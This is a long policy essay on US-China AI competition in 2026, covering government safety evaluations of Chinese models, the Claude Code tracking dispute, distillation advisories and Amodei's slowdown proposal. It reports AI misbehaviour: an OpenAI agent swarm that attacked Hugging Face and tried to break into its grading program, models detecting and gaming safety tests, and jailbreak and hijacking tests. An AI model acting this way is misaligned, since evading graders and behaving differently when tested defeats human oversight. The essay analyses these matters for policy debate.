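CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, assuming that a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. It then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

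The measured delay depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks. But cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, and V4 Pro scored 32% against 71% in cybersecurity and 46% against 79% in abstract reasoning. CAISI estimated the 32% from a sample of the tasks. A tester who gave mathematics more weight would have found a shorter delay.

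CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, to avoid picking flattering ones, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set up the model properly. It also used tasks that it had kept private so that developers couldn't train on them, although this prevents outsiders from checking those tasks for unfairness. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which a body that only wanted to promote American companies could have left out.

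The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI's chart might reflect a political agenda. The chart showed the American lead growing, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish report based on the Financial Times, UK AISI later found the lead shrinking. It estimated that Chinese developers were six to ten months behind in 2025 and had since narrowed the gap to about four months in some cases.

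The British and American testers disagree less than these headlines suggest. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI was measuring skill at cyberattacks. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of an American model from February, a gap of four months. In overall ability, it judged GLM-5.2 similar to an American model from the previous December. So the two governments' testers arrived at about the same figure for cyberattacks, and CAISI's newer result was more favourable to China than its report on DeepSeek.

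Chinese state media prefer to express the gap as a percentage difference in performance. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. This doesn't necessarily contradict a gap of several months. When every model scores above 90% on an easy benchmark, a few points can hide a large difference in ability, so each country can choose an accurate number that suits it.

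### A mixed report on GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the best evidence against the idea that its testers look only for bad news about China. Of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks they tried on each model, none worked on GLM-5.2. An automated search for new attacks was more successful, but GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones.

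GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI tested it as an agent on ten tasks that involved attacking software but weren't framed as openly malicious, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI tested the American and Chinese models under somewhat different conditions. It used the American models through their developers' services, which for the safeguard tests included any extra filters that ordinary customers would encounter. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers instead. CAISI acknowledged that testing Z.ai's service might have given different results, especially on safeguards.

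Whether this comparison was fair depends on who is asking. A British bank that downloads GLM-5.2 gets the model CAISI tested. A customer of Z.ai's own service may get additional protection. Someone comparing how carefully American and Chinese companies train their models needs a test without filters on either side. The comparison hardly matters to criminals, because they can remove an open-weight model's safeguards altogether.

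### Britain and the United States test Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The UK and US governments published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

They first asked K3 to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In its own report that month, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so small differences don't mean much. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

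The testers then had K3 try to break into a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-run bank.

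The assessment acknowledges that it covers only cyberattacks and that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from a single benchmark. But it treats safeguards unevenly. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and reported separately that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Readers therefore learn how K3 behaves with its safeguards on, but not how the American models do.

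The five evaluations differ most in how their publishers presented them.

| Evaluation | What it can support | American models used for comparison | Framing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | DeepSeek had much weaker safeguards | Closed models and one open-weight model | "Adversary AI", in Lutnick's words | Lutnick warned against relying on foreign AI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Censorship varied greatly by language | GPT-5 for the narrative score | Mostly technical | None |
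| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | It trailed on CAISI's mix of tasks | Leading closed models, and a cheaper one for cost | Technical | None |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Its security was better than that of its Chinese rivals | Closed models, with filters on for the safeguard tests | Technical, including good news | None |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | It trailed in cyberattacks but could complete a simple one | Closed models with outer safeguards off | Technical, with Britain as co-author | None |

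After the first report, CAISI's publications read much more like science, but others have used its findings politically. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, stated that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones (CNAS, 2026). The figure came from a test of R1-0528 nine months earlier, and CAISI had since evaluated a newer DeepSeek model.

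### What an equal test would require

A fair comparison would start by testing the models under the same conditions. Testers would compare downloaded models with each other, such as GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's gpt-oss, and commercial services with each other. They would turn the outer safeguards on for every model when measuring protection and off when measuring ability. They would also spend the same effort searching for attacks on each model. CAISI already does some of this, for example by choosing the most effective public attack for each model separately.

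The political test needs more work. CAISI scored models on Chinese propaganda, using American models as a baseline, but did not score them on American propaganda. An even-handed test would add questions on which the US government has a preferred account, such as the grounds for invading Iraq in 2003 or civilian deaths from drone strikes, and count how often each model repeats that account. Researchers from outside both countries should write the list of talking points.

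American models might well do better, since no American law requires a public chatbot to uphold an official ideology. A better result would make CAISI's finding more convincing abroad. If the models did badly, Americans would learn something about products they use every day.

The testers would also have to publish the rates behind any ratio and name the American models that failed. CAISI may find this awkward, because it is the government's main contact with American AI companies and part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. It can still measure accurately, but those duties give it a reason to prefer some results.

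Another difficulty is that both countries' models increasingly detect tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so good results need the same suspicion whichever country the model comes from.

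### The case for restricting Chinese models

The August 2026 Just Security article makes the fullest argument for turning test results into restrictions. Its author formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department and had written for CNAS about the threat from Chinese models. The article opposes an immediate ban because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

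It proposes that the government first test Chinese models regularly, which CAISI could do with a budget of $60 million a year. NIST would then write standards covering resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, hidden backdoors, and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Cloud companies and other large buyers would adopt the standards voluntarily, and federal purchasing rules would follow. Finally, the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to stop American firms from hosting certain models.

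This order has much in its favor. Publishing the evidence first lets Chinese developers and American customers dispute it, and standards that apply to every model come close to a same-standard rule. The article says any model that passed would count as safe, whether American or foreign.

But the last steps don't fit that promise. The article cites as one legal precedent the 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The Commerce Department banned its software, however well it worked, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. If officials applied the same reasoning to Moonshot, K3 could pass every test and still be illegal to host. The article also recommends that Washington "degrade China's AI developers" through tighter chip controls and sanctions, and doesn't make this depend on test results. Those measures might be justified on military grounds,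 but better safeguards would not end them.

Some of its factual claims are also stronger than CAISI's evidence. It calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak", although CAISI had described GLM-5.2's as mixed a month earlier. It says CAISI found that each new Chinese model aligned more closely with the party, in English as well as Chinese. But in December CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, and about as censored in Chinese as the older R1-0528. CAISI's reports on the next three models gave no narrative scores.

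### Who has been getting a free pass?

The article's main complaint is that AI policy experts scrutinised American models while giving China "a free pass". UK AISI began work in 2023, and the author says its many publications covered only American systems until 2026. K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed individually. Chinese companies also disclose less about safety. CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

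British testers had an innocent reason to concentrate on American models, which were the most capable and so potentially the most dangerous. Even in July 2026 they went much further than K3 in the simulated attack. But capability was never a complete reason, because an open-weight model can do harm without being the best in the world if nobody can withdraw it or monitor its users. Testers can also download such a model without the developer's permission, so the British probably should have started sooner.

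Chinese critics make the opposite complaint. In September, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carried a Chinese translation of the CNAS report. In an introduction, the translating journal's editors wrote that Americans use these various "security threats" to lobby for the suppression of China. That is a fairly accurate description of what CNAS and the Just Security article call for, but it is not evidence against the 94% jailbreaking rate.

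China's own testers have found problems too. In July 2025, CAICT, a state research institute, examined 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. CAICT placed only four in its two safest categories and nine in the medium-risk category, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. But CAICT anonymizes most of its results, so customers can't tell which products to avoid. If it named the models, foreign governments could rely less on American tests.

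Timing can be political even when the measurements are sound. According to a firsthand account in Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. Huxiu reports that CNAS has proposed a deadline of 72 hours after each major release. A fixed deadline would stop officials from choosing a convenient moment, but three days is very short. The K3 assessment took a week and covered only cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) needed about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2 and another nine days to publish.

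In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further. Its foreword compares Chinese AI to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone carriers bought and the government later had to pay to remove. The committee recommends building American alternatives and finding out where Chinese models are already running, which would be useful even if the danger is exaggerated. It also warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This worry is reasonable because some models recognise when they are being tested, but it applies to American models too. If lawmakers raise it only against China, a Chinese developer has no way to prove its model safe.

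### China's warning about Claude Code

China's industry ministry issued a similar warning about an American product on 8 July 2026. In a notice from its National Vulnerability Database, the ministry said that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, contained a "security backdoor" that posed a serious threat. According to The Standard's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), the ministry said that a built-in monitoring mechanism in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without their consent. It told users to uninstall those versions or upgrade.

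The main technical claim was right. A Reddit user had taken the program apart on 30 June and found code that checked the computer's time zone and proxy connection to flag Chinese users. The program hid the result in small changes to the date format and punctuation that Anthropic's servers could decode, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Chính phủ Trung Quốc tố Claude Code chứa backdoor do thám*.

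Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, confirmed the tracking. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, he called it an experiment from March to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and said the company was removing it. After the ministry's notice, Anthropic added that people in China had never had permission to use Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

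Anthropic explained its motive in its reply but didn't answer the complaint about consent. A shop may ban someone and still have no right to put a tracker in their bag. The ministry's language was also loaded, because "backdoor" usually suggests a secret way into a computer, whereas the code Anthropic admitted to sent information out. But the ministry's remedy was narrow. The ministry named the affected versions and accepted an upgrade as a fix, while Lutnick had warned against foreign AI in general.

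Commercial rivalry was also present here. Five days before the ministry's notice, Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of distilling its models, told its staff to stop using Claude Code. But if an American had found hidden code singling out Americans in a Chinese programming tool, the US government would almost certainly have issued its own warning. CAISI has instructions to look for that kind of thing.

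### The distillation advisory

In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a warning about distillation that resembled a notice about hackers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models through millions of requests. The companies allegedly hid behind intermediaries called "transfer stations" and shared premium accounts, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

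The agencies give detailed signs of distillation, such as accounts that run day and night, which companies can look for in their own records. Some of the history is less reliable. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until that August. Perhaps the agencies had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but then their dates are wrong. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is careless in a document that accuses companies by name.

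The agencies emphasise economic and strategic harm. They say distillation threatens "U.S. technological leadership". Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it could "close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A country may reasonably want to stop others from copying its companies' work. But that is a different aim from preventing accidents or misuse, and the same concerns would apply to other copied technology, such as a car engine.

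One safety argument is that a distilled model may gain the ability to attack software but not the original model's safeguards, and an open-weight release would then spread that ability permanently.

The agencies' remedies include quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers. That could hurt legitimate customers whom the company misidentifies, and they would not know the answers were unreliable.

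### When Washington cut off its allies

American restrictions have also affected an American company. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which made Anthropic switch both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

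Gold (2026) gives the reason in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Fable was a public version of Mythos, the model known for finding software flaws, with extra safeguards. Amazon told the government it had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

So Washington worries about more than Chinese models with weak safeguards. It acted faster and more severely against Fable than it had against DeepSeek, partly because a closed model has an owner who can switch it off. But nationality was an odd basis for the order. If a jailbreak could turn Fable into a hacking tool, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one, while a Canadian hospital looking for security flaws in its own software would lose access.

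The legal basis was also new. Export controls traditionally govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply them to the mere use of a model. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Outsiders could examine CAISI's case against DeepSeek benchmark by benchmark, but they had no comparable way to judge the case against Fable.

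The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. Those conditions address misuse by anyone, regardless of nationality.

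## Do the people who call for AI safety take sides between states?

Some of the people who call for AI safety also want one country to stay ahead. Amodei is the clearest case, because the slowdown he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* depends on keeping China behind. A government that restricts a rival's AI is doing roughly what its citizens expect, but researchers, campaigners and company heads have no duty to favour their own country, and many of them claim to speak for everybody.

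### From a slowdown to chip limits

Amodei gives two reasons for alarm. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He fears this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

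He saw little sense in a pause when campaigners asked for one in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any great extent, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

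Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, desks, laptops and nearly the same access as its own risk staff, so that they could independently check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

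*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's argument that the lead democracies now hold sets a limit on how far they can slow down. Once American companies had used up that lead, AI projects linked to China's ruling party could pass them. Amodei thinks those projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if the Chinese projects kept control of their systems, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

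An Anthropic co-founder wants the United States to widen its AI lead over China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop smuggling, close off remote access to data centres abroad, and protect American models against theft and distillation. He expects that widening the lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits later.

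The talks could start with a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, and with tests of powerful models before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be more ambitious. Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because verifying it would be extremely difficult. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he welcomed the incident channel between Washington and Beijing but still wanted coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

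### How Beijing answered

Guo Jiakun replied for China's foreign ministry two days after the September essay. He said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that everyone should work together, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. In the reported remarks, he didn't discuss escaped agents or self-improving AI.

A Global Times editorial, quoted in Laurie Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, said that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI through technological barriers and exclude China from global governance. The charge about barriers is fair, but the one about exclusion is weaker because Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

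The newspaper also said that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of loss of control. This is quite a good safety argument, because if American companies learn why a swarm of agents escaped and keep the explanation to themselves, a Chinese company may have to learn it from its own accident. But the US government could share that explanation without selling China chips.

It is less clear whether the commerce ministry was responding to Amodei. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called his essay "further proof" of an American drive for technological hegemony. The Associated Press instead links the ministry's complaint about an American "monopoly" to the distillation advisory of a few days earlier. The ministry may have made both remarks. In either case, Beijing treated a company head's personal essay and a government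 accusation much the same that week.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI the day after Amodei's. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, and he wanted China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks. Like Amodei, he described both a serious danger and a foreign culprit. As far as the published reports show, neither man was replying to the other.

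China Daily accused the American companies of trying to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared their plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also quotes China Daily as saying that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". That condition seems to cover AI-assisted biological weapons, which Amodei has proposed banning.

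Stan reports a more interesting objection from Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen. Liu said that once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Foreigners would then have some reason to treat its safety advice like advice from a weapons manufacturer. Amodei can't easily complain about that, because he has described AI in almost exactly the terms Liu mentions.

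### How much time would a lead buy?

Amodei's case for chip limits as a safety policy holds only if the limits lengthen the American lead, American companies spend the extra months on caution, China does not respond in a way that makes matters worse, and it is safer for American companies to be ahead than for Chinese ones.

The length of the American lead matters because it limits how much American companies could slow down alone without falling behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. Suppose the gap is seven months, and American companies work at half speed for a year while Chinese companies carry on as before. The Americans make six months' progress, the Chinese make twelve, and the lead falls to one month. If the Americans stopped for the whole year, they would finish five months behind.

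On these assumptions, the present lead is too short to allow even one year of Amodei's "extra year or two". Anthropic had earlier proposed locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would allow almost exactly that much time. In that paper, the company mentioned safety talks with Chinese experts as a further benefit of a large lead, but most of the argument was about democracies winning.

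### Do chip limits lengthen the lead?

The United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that steers people towards careers tackling large global problems, including AI risk. In a forecast that Anthropic cites, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Huawei supplies only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

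America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only about half a year. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models. ChinaTalk instead calls it "drafting", a cycling term for saving effort by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies can copy techniques that Americans have already proved, buy similar training material more cheaply and read researchers' blogs. ChinaTalk estimates that without any of this, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

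Chip limits alone would not stop most drafting, since reading a blog doesn't require an advanced chip, but they would make it harder for Chinese companies to use what they learn. Stopping exports of chipmaking tools could eventually have a much larger effect. A report discussed in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* projects that, if those exports stopped now, China might make about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s.

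These dates are a problem for Amodei's argument. He thinks a dangerous swarm could appear within 6 to 12 months, but his wider lead would take three to five years, and the tool limits would take around a decade to have their full effect. Jeffrey Ding had already objected in his newsletter, ChinAI, that the case for export controls is strongest if AI transforms the world soon, and that with more time China could build its own chip industry. The tool limits also complicate Ding's argument, because they target the industry he expects China to build.

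Amodei could answer that some measures work faster, since a company that loses access to a rented data centre is affected within weeks. The present lead might also have been shorter without the export controls of the past four years, although nobody can test this.

### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

American officials have shown little wish to slow AI development. Trump responded to the essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and after meeting Xi later that month he said he would not be putting on the brakes. Tarun Chhabra, who handles national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee in written testimony in December 2025 that the aim was for American frontier developers to "remain dominant", and he treated chips as the most important means (Chhabra, 2025). A country can stay dominant while developing AI slowly, but dominance doesn't ensure that it will.

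Anthropic has given up a little of its lead. In November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants Congress to make that wait 60 to 90 days by law.

A six-week delay is about a fifth of the gap with China as ChinaTalk measures it, so it isn't trivial. But it applies only to Anthropic, whose nearest competitors are American. OpenAI and Google could pass Anthropic long before a Chinese company did. This makes domestic rules at least as important to Amodei's plan as chip limits, and he asks for both.

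ChinaTalk also questions whether caution shrinks the American lead as quickly as the simple arithmetic suggests. If American companies hold new models back for six more months, Chinese companies also have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from them, so the gap may hardly change. Cutting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in AI ability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. If a step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its chips would fall behind by less than a third of a step.

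This finding favors slowing down now over waiting until the lead is longer. Chip limits still matter, though, because ChinaTalk's estimate relies partly on China being short of chips. Delaying releases would not deal with Amodei's main fear, because the OpenAI agents escaped during training, when customers had no access to them.

### What would China do in response?

This problem is usually called the security dilemma. One country takes a step it regards as defensive, its rival sees preparation for an attack and responds, and both end up less safe. Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, criticises Amodei for ignoring the concept and says that he makes the arms race he fears more likely by stressing hostility to China. The forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* reproduces the passage.

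Bauschard warns that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were about to gain a permanent advantage, they might act while they still could, against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or against the American AI industry itself. They might do so even if Americans saw the lead as a safety margin. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that treating AI as a contest with a single winner raises the risk of war over Taiwan.

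A similar warning comes from a formal model in a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, describes the model, in which two players choose between pausing and racing. Their choices depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how harmful a loss of control would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists.

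In the model, both players pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if the prize looks large and the danger small. In between, both may want to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the player behind races to catch up. Sinha thinks Amodei is worried about this last case. According to Sinha, the player behind stops racing in the model when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. He counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

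That result is a little surprising, since a player who is far enough behind should gain nothing by rushing. Sinha gives no figures that would explain it. But the point about fear seems right, and it suggests an easy test of how serious the United States is. If Washington wants Chinese companies to be more careful, it could show their engineers exactly what the OpenAI agents did.

The best reply to these objections is that a close race discourages caution. When two developers are level, neither can delay by a month without falling behind, so someone who wants caution should prefer a race in which the leader has time to spare. A government that expects to catch up soon also has little reason to sign an agreement now. The predicted escalation has been mild so far. Beijing has objected to American chip controls for four years and has still agreed to talks on AI incidents.

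This reply justifies keeping a modest lead. It doesn't show that a much larger lead would be better, because the danger Bauschard describes grows with the lead. Four years of protests about a gap of several months are weak evidence of how China would respond to a gap of two years.

### Are American companies safer hands?

Amodei's claim that American companies are carefully preventing alignment risks is the least convincing part of his argument, because his own essay is about their failure to do so. Chinese developers publish less about safety, and in 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's safeguards far weaker than American ones. But its tests measured protection against malicious users, not whether a company can control its own agents.

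Amodei's political argument is that an autocracy with the most powerful AI would threaten everyone else's freedom. This doesn't depend on who has better engineers. People in democracies will mostly find it persuasive, and it is a reason to want China to lose the race, even if that makes AI somewhat less safe. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says what China would have to lead in to pose this threat, or by how much or for how long. A country might have the best model in September and lose first place in October without being able to dominate anyone in either month, since drones, for example, also need factories, minerals and trained soldiers.

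The chip limits affect third countries too. Sinha writes that for a country in third place, such as India, every measure for slowing China also slows anyone else. That is probably too strong, since Washington can license sales to friendly countries, though India would have to ask for the licence.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Others besides Chinese newspapers suspect that Amodei's plan is good for business. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarks that Amodei is very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. The company has since gone public, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the training delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading proves very little, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do the company serious harm.

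Amodei supported limits on chip exports long before he wanted a slowdown. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world" (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). Later that month, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei wrote that export controls served to keep democratic nations "at the forefront of AI development". By September 2026, he saw the same controls as a way to make caution possible.

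A critic could say that Amodei already supported chip limits and then found a new argument for them. A more generous explanation is that he has always wanted both a lead for democracies and safe AI. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarises a January 2026 essay in which he said that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. We can't tell from the history which explanation is right, but it does show that he would probably favour chip limits even if they gave no extra time for safety work. His support for them is therefore weak evidence that they do.

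Delaying a model costs Anthropic money, and so might giving METR's staff a desk and the right to report what they see. Chip limits on China cost Anthropic almost nothing and handicap some of its competitors, which is a reason to check the argument for chip limits more carefully than the argument for delays.

Opponents also have interests. Sinha reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump to stop a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the three leading companies. They may have been right, but Nvidia sells the chips, and the other two companies were trying to catch up. A month later Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's essay, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of them named a speed, so endorsing the essay didn't commit them to anything either.

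### Advocates who don't start from a national lead

Amodei's essay calling for pacing links to an earlier open letter on the subject, which came out at the end of July, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Support for AI safety then spread quickly to people with very different ideologies. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson both took up the cause, though many on the left had previously seen safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies.

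Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI, thinks the whole idea of pacing is too timid (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14-day waiting period, he revised the comparison to slowing to 85 km/h.

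Häggström's position is attractive because, if AI development is about to end in catastrophe, it makes no difference which country is leading it. This position almost completely escapes the charge of geopolitical bias. But it requires every developer to stop, including those in China, and Amodei is right that nobody yet knows how to verify that they have. Amodei's narrower agreements would be easier to reach, but they would allow development to continue.

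One can also support chip limits without the hostile language. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more worried about extinction than Amodei is. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on Amodei's January essay, he agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads anywhere good. In his view, a state can refuse to sell a dangerous product without telling the customer that it intends to dominate the century, whereas Beijing's replies treat the two as the same.

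### A DeepSeek researcher who fears the race

Some people in Chinese AI companies also fear the race. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post in September that spread widely in China. He expects AI to match his programming skill within six months or a year. He wrote that if he stopped work or sabotaged the training, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race".

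Amodei reasons about China in much the same way, but Liu proposes the opposite remedy. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and says he doesn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it. He particularly doesn't want Anthropic to control it. His preference suits DeepSeek, which gives its models away, just as Amodei's suits Anthropic. It also creates a safety problem, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Even so, Amodei's talk of widening the lead seems to have lost him the trust of Liu, an engineer who already agreed with him that the race was destructive.

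### When Washington treated Anthropic as the risk

Amodei has called for an American lead more openly than almost any other safety advocate, but his company, Anthropic, still came into conflict with the American government. In March 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, as Sinha notes, by formally designating it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

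The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. As of mid-November the appeals ruling stood.

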